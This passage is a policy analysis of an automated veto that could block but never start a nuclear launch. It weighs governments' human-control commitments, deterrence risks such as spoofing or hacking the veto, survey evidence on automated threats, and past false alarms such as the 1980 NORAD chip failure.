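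It also matters why the leader would ignore the advice. Sankaran imagines people who dread starting a war by accident. Advice may be enough for them, since they would presumably welcome good evidence that an alarm was false. A reckless leader is more like the motivated actors in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, but he may order a strike when there is no warning to check. An order check that blocked every launch without a detected nuclear attack would stop him, but it would also prevent the country from using nuclear weapons first. Geist and Lohn recount that during the Cold War the United States tried to convince its allies that it might answer a conventional Soviet attack in Europe with nuclear weapons. Such a check would have prevented it from carrying out that threat.

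A binding veto would also meet political resistance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts a public outcry at any suggestion of putting AI in charge of nuclear decisions, and reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". The public might react differently to a machine that could only stop a launch. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports binding prohibitions on AI in "nuclear deployment pipelines", which seems broad enough to cover a veto.

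### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

Another way to judge a veto is by how much it would reduce the risk of an accidental launch. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want states to set a maximum acceptable probability for such a launch. They argue that a promise to keep humans involved does not show that the risk is low.

Saltini and Pan propose setting a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, a method they borrow from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first told reactor operators which safety features to install. After a major study of reactor risks in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they gradually paid more attention to the probability of an accident. By 1986 they had set a benchmark for large releases of radioactive material of less than one per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, Saltini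 and Pan suggest, as an example, a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and traces each way the safeguards might catch or miss it. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI that produces false data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original source. If every safeguard fails, the data could lead to a recommendation to strike. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along that path, then add up the results for all possible starting faults.

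A veto would be one more safeguard in the tree. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Step | Rate or probability |
|---|---|
| A serious false threat report appears | once in 10 years |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 10 |
| Accidental launch without a veto | 1 in 1 million a year |
| The veto misses the error | 1 in 20 |
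| Accidental launch with a veto | 1 in 20 million a year |

In this example the veto brings the system within the limit. But the relevant probability is the chance that the veto misses an error everyone else has already missed. If the veto relies on the same sensors, it might miss half of those errors, and the risk would be 1 in 2 million a year, five times the limit. Operators might also come to rely on the veto and become less careful. If they missed one false report in five instead of one in 100, the whole benefit would disappear.

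Saltini and Pan's approach would let states meet the limit in any way they liked, with or without a veto. That flexibility could be risky if a government used an optimistic estimate of the veto's accuracy to justify removing a human check. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failings, so they would keep several layers of safeguards. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. The Fletcher Committee had similar doubts about the tiny probabilities quoted for Minuteman. An international limit would also be difficult to enforce if Lin is right that no agreement restricting AI in nuclear command could be verified.

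Even an accurate estimate of the risk of accidental launch would measure only part of what a veto does. It would not count the benefit of an order check that stopped a reckless but deliberate order, because such an order is not an accident. A machine that blocked every launch would meet the limit on accidental launches but leave the country with no usable deterrent. A government that judged a veto by that limit would need a second one, on the probability that a valid order fails.

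## The case for leaving the power to stop with people as well

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Officials wrote those promises with machine launches in mind, and none of the main texts mentions a machine that could only stop a launch. Opponents of a machine veto therefore have to show that the promises, or the reasons behind them, apply to stopping a launch as well as starting one.

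### What governments have promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." Chris McGuire, who worked with the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea odd when he suggested a similar statement in mid-2021. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's formal statement of nuclear policy, nevertheless included a broader commitment. The table gives the key words of that commitment and the other main ones. Most come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Congress's comes from *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and the UN General Assembly's from *Possible risks of the integration of artificial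 intelligence* (2025).

| Text | Key words |
|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| Joint US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use |
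| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over NC3; systems that "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use |
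| US report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use |

Each text can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, nobody may launch without a human decision, and a veto never conflicts with that. On the broad reading, a machine also may not stand between an authorised human decision and the launch, so a hard stop is a breach and a soft stop is open to argument.

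Existing hardware gives some support to the narrow reading. A strong link that locks after one wrong step is a hard stop, yet no government seems to think it breaks a promise about human control. Anyone who prefers the broad reading therefore has to limit it, perhaps to machines that assess whether an order is wise or well founded, which a lock that rejects a wrong code does not do.

### Informing, executing and terminating

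The word "terminate" in the Nuclear Posture Review probably refers to ending a nuclear operation already under way. According to Shanahan, carrying out nuclear decisions in American doctrine includes "execution, termination, destruction, and disablement", and "termination" seems to have that meaning in this list. An order check would normally act earlier, before nuclear use began, so the Review probably isn't the clearest rejection of a machine veto, though the word makes it look like one.

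The words "executing" and "initiate" are a bigger problem for a veto. Passing on the president's order is surely critical to executing his decision to launch. If a hard stop acts at that point, nobody can complete the step, so it is hard to claim that a human is in the loop. A defender could answer that the sentence requires human involvement but doesn't forbid extra conditions. The president still decides and the crew still turn their keys. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk that the sentence appeared in a paragraph on unintended escalation, the danger a veto is meant to reduce.

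A soft stop fits the sentence better because an officer can lift it. A strict reader might still object, but the objection seems weak. It relies on a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs his authorisation to engage a target, and "on the loop" if he can only intervene to stop an automated action. By analogy, an officer who can undo a machine's stop is only on the loop. But the definition is about attacking targets, and a machine that stops a launch isn't attacking one.

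Checks on warnings raise a separate difficulty, as Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data. The word "informing" suggests that it does. If so, a hard stop that kept a warning from the president would be a fairly plain breach, while a soft stop that a watch officer could release would not. Lin also points out that even a fully automated warning process that ended in a recommendation would technically keep a human in the loop. On that lenient view, a hard stop on warnings might be allowed, provided that a person still made the launch decision.

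The joint paper of August 2022 is France's main commitment, and France cited it again in its report to the 2026 treaty conference. The paper doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a veto based on fixed rules. It covers all "sovereign decisions" about nuclear use, including the choice not to retaliate. A hard stop that blocked a leader who wanted to fire would take that choice away from people. On the narrow reading, however, the machine would only have failed to carry out a human decision. A soft stop would meet the demand for "human control and involvement" as long as the officer really could lift it.

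### The decision to use, and control of the system

The Biden-Xi statement is easier to reconcile with a veto because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a machine with a hard stop cannot make. In the Chinese account of the meeting, which Lin quotes, humans control that decision "instead of AI", so the two presidents were probably thinking of machines that replace a leader. On a broader reading, though, a leader does not control the decision if software can cancel it. A soft stop would leave the final choice with a person, though that person might be an officer instead of the leader. Vaddi would not call the statement an agreement, only a sign that both countries have the same intent.

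Section 1638 also favours the narrow reading. It requires positive human actions, so somebody must act before a launch, and a machine veto would not change that. But the same sentence says AI should not compromise the functionality of weapons or the validation of messages from command authorities. A hard stop that rejected a genuine order would do that, and a soft stop might do it temporarily. A check that caught forged orders would strengthen validation. Encode helped to develop the section, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes it as keeping "final authorization" under human control. If the president's authorisation is final, no machine should have to approve it afterwards.

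The British commitment leaves less room for a hard stop because it specifies *political* control. If software blocked an order from the prime minister, political control would have lapsed. Ministers might reply that they had kept control by approving the software in advance. Even a soft stop is slightly awkward, because the person able to lift it would probably be a military officer, who would be overruling the prime minister if he declined.

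In the first paragraph of the UN resolution, the General Assembly demands human control over the command systems themselves. A hard stop that nobody could lift would be a part of those systems outside human control. A soft stop, or a hard stop that a separate human authority could lift, would probably comply. The second paragraph urges states to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions on use, which would allow all of these stops. The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and the United States voted against it, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. The resolution is therefore little evidence of what those states have accepted.

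Other nuclear powers have used looser language. Russia told the 2026 conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. A soft stop would satisfy this, but a hard stop on a leader's order would make the machine decisive in that case. China said in a 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". A veto could serve that purpose, but a hard stop would put part of the system beyond human control.

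### American texts in 2026

The Trump administration has not issued a new Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that he did not plan a formal review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He is instead leading a less formal nuclear strategy review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The May 2026 report therefore appears to contain the most recent official American wording.

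In that report the administration kept the word "terminate" but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The promise could now be wider, since it no longer applies only to critical actions, or looser, since one human somewhere in the process might be enough. Even a hard stop might comply with the looser reading, but the wider reading would count against it much as the 2022 sentence does. A soft stop seems acceptable under either reading.

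Congress has been considering stricter language. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The ban would not cover a veto, because a veto does not initiate a launch or detonation. But the bill also requires that people be able to intervene in the systems it covers and take manual control. If it covered a nuclear veto, this requirement would rule out a hard stop.

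A separate proposal, U.S. Congress' *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. That ban might cover an order check that must approve each order and pass it on, even one with only a soft stop. A checker that watches the line and interrupts only when it objects would be legally safer. Neither proposal was law by early October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put such limits in the defence act.

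A presidential memorandum of 5 June also supports the broad reading. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects "operational authorities and the chain of command", in the words of the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A machine that blocks a president's order is hard to reconcile with the chain of command, unless the president has instructed it to block such orders. A soft stop that an officer must lift when ordered to would be easier to defend.

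### Accountability

Everyone knows who made the decision if a president launches on a false alarm, but if software blocks a justified response, nobody on duty chose that result. The president ordered the launch, the crew were ready to obey, and the engineers may have left years before. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told senators in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a French defence ethics committee also wants clear chains of responsibility, whatever functions an AI performs.

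A government could meet part of this objection by making a named official responsible for the veto's rules. That official would answer for a wrongful veto much as a minister answers for a faulty safety regulation. Punishment afterwards may matter less here than in other fields, since the courts and legislatures might not survive the war. Accountability matters more before the decision, because people take more care when they expect to answer for what they decide. A soft stop keeps this incentive because an officer still decides whether to lift it.

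Lin gives a related reason for keeping people involved, which is that decisions about nuclear weapons call for wisdom, compassion and mercy. He adds that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make those decisions. But this is a stronger argument against letting machines launch weapons than against letting them stop a launch. A compassionate president can still refuse to fire if a machine has a veto. The machine overrides his judgement only when he wants to launch, which he would seldom do out of mercy.

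### The president's sole authority

American doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, defines nuclear command and control as authority that the president exercises "as the chief executive and head of state". A machine that blocked his order would overrule an elected leader, which his military advisers are not allowed to do. McGuire thinks AI has to be throughout the command system, but he too says that "pressing the button must stay with the president."

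This argument does not apply to every check. Software that stops a forged order protects the president's authority from impostors. A warning check does not directly overrule him, because he has not yet ordered anything. A hard stop at that stage, however, could prevent him from learning that he had a decision to make.

A president might also consent to the veto in advance, ordering the military to install it while he is calm because he knows he might judge badly in a crisis. But if he can switch it off during the crisis, it restrains him only as long as he wants to be restrained. If he can't, his earlier decision overrides his later one, which may rest on better information. His successor would have a stronger objection, having never agreed to the limit.

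The sole-authority argument will not persuade people who think one person should not have this power, since any effective check, including a rule requiring the vice president's agreement, must be able to overrule the president. But they still have a reason to prefer a human check to an automated one, because a vice president can hear the president's reasons, ask questions and notice something nobody planned for, and voters can remove her. So the better version of the argument is that any power to refuse the president should belong to someone answerable to the public.

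Some governments doubt that human decisions to use nuclear weapons deserve protection. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states privately worried that a principle of human control might legitimise such decisions. For that reason, the final version of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI left out a sentence on the subject. These governments might see the veto's power to overrule a leader who wants to launch as an advantage.

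The argument also changes from country to country. In India only a political council can authorise nuclear use, so a machine would override a group's decision. In China the authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers. The argument from elections does not apply there, but a leader who has gathered that much power is unlikely to let software limit it.

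Even McGuire limits his claim to the first use of nuclear weapons. Once they "start flying", he expects commanders to delegate decisions and AI to make many of them, perhaps including some about further use. If presidents would accept that, it is harder to argue that sole authority rules out a machine that can only stop nuclear use. The Nuclear Posture Review seems stricter than McGuire because it also covers decisions to terminate nuclear use, which arise after the war has started.

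### Who writes the rules

A veto's rules are a form of nuclear policy. A rule against launching without a detected nuclear attack, for example, amounts to a ban on using nuclear weapons first. On the formula given earlier, raising the required probability of an attack from 90% to 95% means treating a launch on a false alarm as 19 times as harmful as a failure to answer a real attack, instead of nine times. Whoever chose that probability would be making a moral judgement that most people would expect a president or a legislature to make.

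A president could at least read and approve such a fixed rule. With machine learning, Lin explains, the rules are a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. An official who approved such a system would be relying on its test results without knowing what it would block, and the people who chose its training examples would have shaped the policy without stating it.

A private supplier might also hold some of this power. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang recounts that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes removing safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about limits on what a model may do, which is different from a veto on a president. But a department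 that objected to those limits would probably not accept a supplier's limits on a nuclear order either.

Supporters of a veto can reply that officials would write its rules in advance, with time to consult lawyers, scientists and allies, whereas a president in a crisis may have only minutes. That is a real advantage. But publishing the rules would show an enemy how to trigger them, and keeping them secret would reduce the advantage. The veto also offers little protection against a reckless president who can change the rules alone.

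Automated stops can avoid the problem of authority if they act only on other machines. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and to commit formally to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two proposals are consistent because a firebreak would restrict software without blocking the president's orders.

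### Advice without a veto

The main alternative is a machine that can advise against nuclear use but cannot delay or block it. Sankaran's algorithm and the trusted adviser that Geist and Lohn imagine both work this way. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports another advisory use, in which language models would help the Pentagon understand how a conflict might escalate while humans keep the launch decision.

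Advice fits all the commitments above more easily than a veto does. The president can accept or reject it and remains responsible for the result. If the advisory system breaks down, the president loses one source of information but can still act. Kimball warns, however, that commanders may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. People may also trust a machine too readily, a problem called automation bias. Shanahan therefore wants leaders to know what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive.

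The opposite danger is that leaders ignore the system. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The article presents this as a reason AI will not lead a president into nuclear war, but the same confidence in his own judgement could make him dismiss a correct warning that no attack is under way. The article also says that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, so an objection that arrives after the president has decided to retaliate may come too late.

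A designer could make advice harder to ignore without making it binding. The system might hold the order until the president or a senior adviser acknowledged its objection, and record the answer. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the order would go out with the objection attached. Since silence would not cancel the order, killing the president during those seconds would not block it. A mistaken leader would get one more chance to notice the error, and everyone in the conference would know that he had seen the evidence. A leader determined to launch could still do so by acknowledging the objection.

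## The case that an automated veto weakens deterrence

A country deters nuclear attack by convincing rivals that it will retaliate, and a device that can stop a valid launch order gives them reason to hope that the country won't. A binding veto also gives an enemy a mechanism to attack inside the launch process, whereas an advisory system leaves little to attack except the leader's judgement.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear command, argued in 2019 in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that deterrence depends on an adversary believing that he cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent its retaliation or stop it from commanding its nuclear forces. Nobody seems to have published a full argument against an automated veto on these grounds, but such an argument could combine this premise with other writers' warnings about hacking and deception.

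Test results could understate the danger, because an error rate is an average over the cases tested and an enemy can choose how to attack. A machine that wrongly blocks 1% of valid orders in testing might block every order to respond to one particular kind of attack. An enemy who discovered this would presumably use that attack.

### Deceiving the veto

If an automated system checks warnings before a launch, an enemy would want its real attack to look like a false alarm, for example by using a flight pattern that an AI classifies as safe, as Geist and Lohn describe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms. A hostile state gains more from fooling a machine that can stop a launch than from fooling one that can start it, because it has a strong reason to hide a real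 attack but little reason to fake one and suffer the response.

Some newer weapons are already hard to detect. Lowther and McGiffin describe cruise missiles that fly low, take roundabout routes and reach a target from several directions at once, and a Russian launcher that looks like a shipping container. They worry that such missiles could destroy parts of the command system before it responds. An order check that required a detected attack would make this worse, because it would block a president's order to retaliate if radar had detected too few of the missiles.

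A designer could limit the damage by making the veto lift automatically once nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. The Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions, and hiding an explosion from such sensors would be much harder than hiding a missile from radar. An enemy who falsely triggered the veto would then gain only the time before the first detonations. The enemy might also destroy the sensors or cut their links, so the veto would need several independent ways to lift, and each would give a rogue insider another way around it.

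### Disabling forces through the veto

An enemy could also break into the veto and trigger it. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that hackers could exploit automated launch systems to start a war between their enemies or to erode a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A veto is an easier tool for the second purpose. An intruder must break or jam something to stop a force that has no veto, whereas a hard stop already has a built-in way to block every weapon it covers.

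Keeping the system off the internet would not be enough to protect it from cyber attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack that reached Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. It also describes wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. This suggests that some people would treat a way into the enemy's command system as an opportunity, though the figures don't show that the exploit caused the attacks, and players may take risks that real leaders wouldn't.

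One defence is to use several checkers of different designs. Lowther and McGiffin recommend this for warning data in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a follow-up article in War on the Rocks. In their scheme, several algorithms must agree before the data go forward, and a person steps in if the algorithms disagree.

The designer of a veto would have to decide how many checkers must object to stop an order. Suppose there are three, each of which wrongly objects to 5% of valid orders and misses 20% of bad ones, with independent errors. If any one of them can stop an order, they wrongly stop about 14% of valid orders and miss under 1% of bad ones. If all three must object, they wrongly stop about one valid order in 8,000 but miss 49% of bad ones. Requiring all three also makes sabotage harder, because an intruder must take over every checker. But if the checkers rely on the same sensors,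 a single deception may fool them all.

### A rival who believes he can stop the response

A rival who wrongly believes he can trigger a veto might attack. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A country's cyber forces could make that mistake about their own tools. The defender would struggle to correct the mistake, because he may not know the rival's plan and cannot show that it would fail without revealing how the veto works.

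We can estimate how confident the rival would have to be. Let *G* be what he expects to gain from an attack that goes unanswered, *C* what retaliation would cost him, *K* the harm he expects if he holds back, and *s* the probability he gives to there being no retaliation. On a crude comparison of expected harm, he prefers to attack when

(1 − *s*)*C* − *sG* < *K*, or equivalently *s* > (*C* − *K*)/(*C* + *G*).

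Suppose *C* is 50 times *G*. In peacetime he expects little harm from holding back, so *K* is close to zero and he must be more than 98% sure that no response will come. Few people could be that sure of a trick they had never tried on the real system. But suppose that in a crisis he sees a 20% chance that the other side will strike first and do him the same harm *C*. Then *K* is 10 times *G*, and he needs to be only about 78% sure. A suspected weakness in the veto is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when the veto is also most likely to be needed.

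The country with the veto might react badly to the same suspicion. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider found that many wargame players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate their launch capability completely. Their games were short and stressful, and they seldom worked out how the automation would work. But leaders who thought an enemy had gained access to their veto system might feel a similar urge.

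### Automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin propose automation that would do the opposite of a veto. They fear that fast or stealthy weapons will leave a president too little time to respond. They consider building forces that can survive a first strike, striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and giving rivals equally short warning, and find drawbacks in each. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces. They do not insist on it, and say their main concern is that current plans ignore the shrinking time for decision. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that interest in their article had been "mostly critical".

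Their follow-up article, five years later, is more definite. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind him of his choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, he could switch to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so.

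Automatic mode would deal with a leader who is dead, out of contact or hesitating, but a convincing false alarm could start a nuclear war without anyone deciding to. Lowther and McGiffin guard against this mainly by requiring the algorithms' results to agree, and that requirement can itself block a launch. An enemy who could change one algorithm's result so that it no longer matched the others would halt the automatic response until a person stepped in. If everyone with the authority to step in was dead or cut off, the enemy would have prevented the retaliation that the system was supposed to guarantee. So even this design has some of the weakness that critics can find in a veto.

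Perimeter was probably less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz, like the journalist David Hoffman, describe people in a bunker making the final decision, and they add that Soviet leaders had to activate the system first. Horowitz notes that sources disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said it had been improved and still worked.

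A veto could be combined with a back-up launch system like Perimeter, which supposedly lets leaders wait because they are sure of retaliation. If a country is sure it can retaliate after nuclear explosions, it loses less by letting a machine stop a launch before them. But if the back-up could launch by itself, the combination would not be veto-only automation. Leaving the decision to officers in a bunker would avoid this problem, but it would give launch authority to people far below the president.

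### What the experiments on automated threats measured

The best evidence on how people react to automated nuclear forces comes from three British surveys, which Schwartz and Horowitz first reported in *Out of the Loop* and later published in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

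In one version of the threat, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer has the final say. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. For the second and third surveys, the researchers removed the sentences about who makes the final decision, which weakened the contrast and made the test harder. Members of Parliament read both versions, in random order.

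| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
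| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Automation made the public, but not the politicians, more likely to believe the threat. The politicians were still less willing to defy an automated threat, but only by 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure what a computer would do, or thought an automated threat would make it easier to explain a retreat to voters. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of the public supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

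Schwartz and Horowitz explain the results by comparing a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out the window wins because the other driver can see that he can no longer turn. An automated launch system has a similar effect because it would carry out the threat even though doing so would be suicidal. By the same reasoning, a veto should make a nuclear threat less believable because it adds another way for the launch not to happen.

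The surveys cannot show how large that effect would be, because no respondent compared an ordinary nuclear threat with one that a machine could block. The surveys also concerned a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, and people had good reason to doubt that a human leader would carry it out. Most people would probably expect a leader to retaliate after a nuclear attack on his own country. In that case the veto might be the main source of doubt, and its effect could be larger than any in the table. The effect could also be negligible if the veto only delayed the response.

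The politicians' reaction even gives a reason to doubt the objection. If uncertainty about a machine made them more cautious, it might also make a rival more cautious when he doesn't know what would trigger a veto. The rival would have far more at stake, since he would be deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed country rather than answering a survey.

A veto could also commit a leader to restraint. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first is easy to break, but rivals would find it more believable if they knew that an automated check would block an order for first use. This would weaken the protection of allies that depend on the threat of first use. President Charles de Gaulle of France already doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", and such a check would have confirmed his doubts.

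### Submarines and small arsenals

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires considering the forces it helps to control. For a veto, the main question is which weapons the country could still fire if the system wrongly delayed a launch.

Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads, 600 on submarines at sea and 400 in silos, and another has 50, all in silos. If an attack destroyed 95% of each country's silo-based warheads before they could be launched, the larger country would still have 620 warheads, while the smaller would have two or three, which missile defences might stop. A rival who tricked the veto system into blocking a prompt launch would therefore still face overwhelming retaliation from the larger country, but might face none from the smaller one.

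For a country with many missiles at sea, a veto that applies only to launch on warning therefore does little harm to deterrence. Lowther and McGiffin accept that forces built to absorb a first strike could deter one. They object to the consequences, which include many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and major changes to modernisation plans, such as putting missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos.

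This reply fails if the veto also covers the submarines. A check on the launch order sent to every force could block the submarines along with the silos. To exempt the submarines, engineers would have to put the check only in the launch centres of the land-based missiles, or lift it for all forces after the first detonations. The submarines would also need a surviving leader who could still reach them, unless their captains already had instructions or authority to fire.

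AI might also make submarines easier to find. Lin warns that an adversary who could locate them with AI and advanced sensors might be tempted to try a disarming strike. Horowitz doubts that submarines will become that easy to find. Underwater drones communicate poorly and would have to be quiet and long-lasting, and watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take a huge number of sensors. He is also sceptical about attacks on mobile land-based missiles, which can move after a sensor spots them and before a weapon arrives.

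Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that feared losing its few missiles would be more likely to consider automated retaliation and less likely to accept a veto, even though it needs more protection against a hasty launch.

### Announcing a veto and proving it

A veto can prevent a launch on a false alarm even if rivals don't know it exists, whereas an automated threat works only if the adversary knows about it. A government worried about deterrence might therefore keep its veto secret. But a secret veto doesn't reassure rivals, and a leak during a crisis could be worse than an early announcement, because rivals would learn of a possible weakness when they were most tempted to exploit it.

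A government could announce that it had an automated veto on launch on warning, but it would have to keep secret the sensor patterns and thresholds that trigger the veto. It might also disclose that the veto lifts after a nuclear explosion and does not apply to submarines, since these facts make an attack less attractive.

Rivals would have trouble checking any of this. Lin explains that satellite images can reveal the construction of silos and submarines, but not software. On-site inspectors would have to view the code running on a computer to learn what it does, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that agreed limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable." He is writing about capabilities that would help a country destroy its rivals' forces, but the same difficulty applies to a safeguard. Inspectors would have to confirm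 that the veto was installed and connected, and that nobody could bypass it. Inspectors who studied it that closely would also learn how to trigger it.

Schwartz and Horowitz see the same obstacle to proving that a launch system is automated, and add that states may bluff. A government might claim a veto it lacks to look responsible, or deny one it has to look resolute. Spies or intercepted messages could help rivals judge such claims, and a government caught lying would be less likely to be believed next time. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a treaty against automated launch, because a formal promise makes cheating more damaging to the cheater even if nobody can verify compliance. A joint declaration about vetoes might have some value for the same reason, but governments would have to agree on what counts as a veto. Kimball points out that they have not even agreed on definitions for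 keeping a human in the loop.

The lack of verification weakens the case against a veto as well as the case for it. A rival who cannot confirm that a veto exists and is switched on may doubt a foreign leader's promise of restraint, but he would be reckless to rely on that promise in planning a first strike.

If the president can switch off the veto, he might do so in a crisis because he fears sabotage, and a rival that found out might think he was preparing to launch. Explaining publicly that he feared sabotage would not settle the matter, because he would say the same thing if he were planning an attack.

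## How well a machine can tell a false alarm from an attack

A machine with a veto can prevent a launch on a false alarm only if it can tell that the alarm is false. No government seems to have published a test of an AI check on real attack warnings. The closest substitute is to examine what evidence such a check would have had during past false alarms, as we do for five of them below.

| When and where | What the system reported | What had happened |
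|---|---|---|
| October 1960, Thule, Greenland | A missile attack | The rising Moon reflected the radar's signals |
| November 1979, NORAD | A massive Soviet attack | A training tape was running in a live computer |
| June 1980, NORAD | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A computer chip had failed |
| September 1983, near Moscow | Five American missiles | Sunlight on clouds looked to a satellite like rocket exhaust |
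| January 1995, northern Russia | One missile, possibly from a submarine | Norway had launched a research rocket |

### What exposed each alarm

The 1980 false alarm would have been the easiest for a machine to catch. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed Soviet missiles on the way, and bomber crews started their engines. But the missile counts made no sense, NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and the satellite and radar sites had detected nothing. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts, and was inserting digits where the missile count should have been zero. A machine connected to both ends of the line could have detected at once that the messages received differed from those sent. Even without AI, an ordinary error-detecting code could have rejected the garbled messages. A machine with access only to the screens at Strategic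 Air Command would have had much less evidence that the alarm was false.

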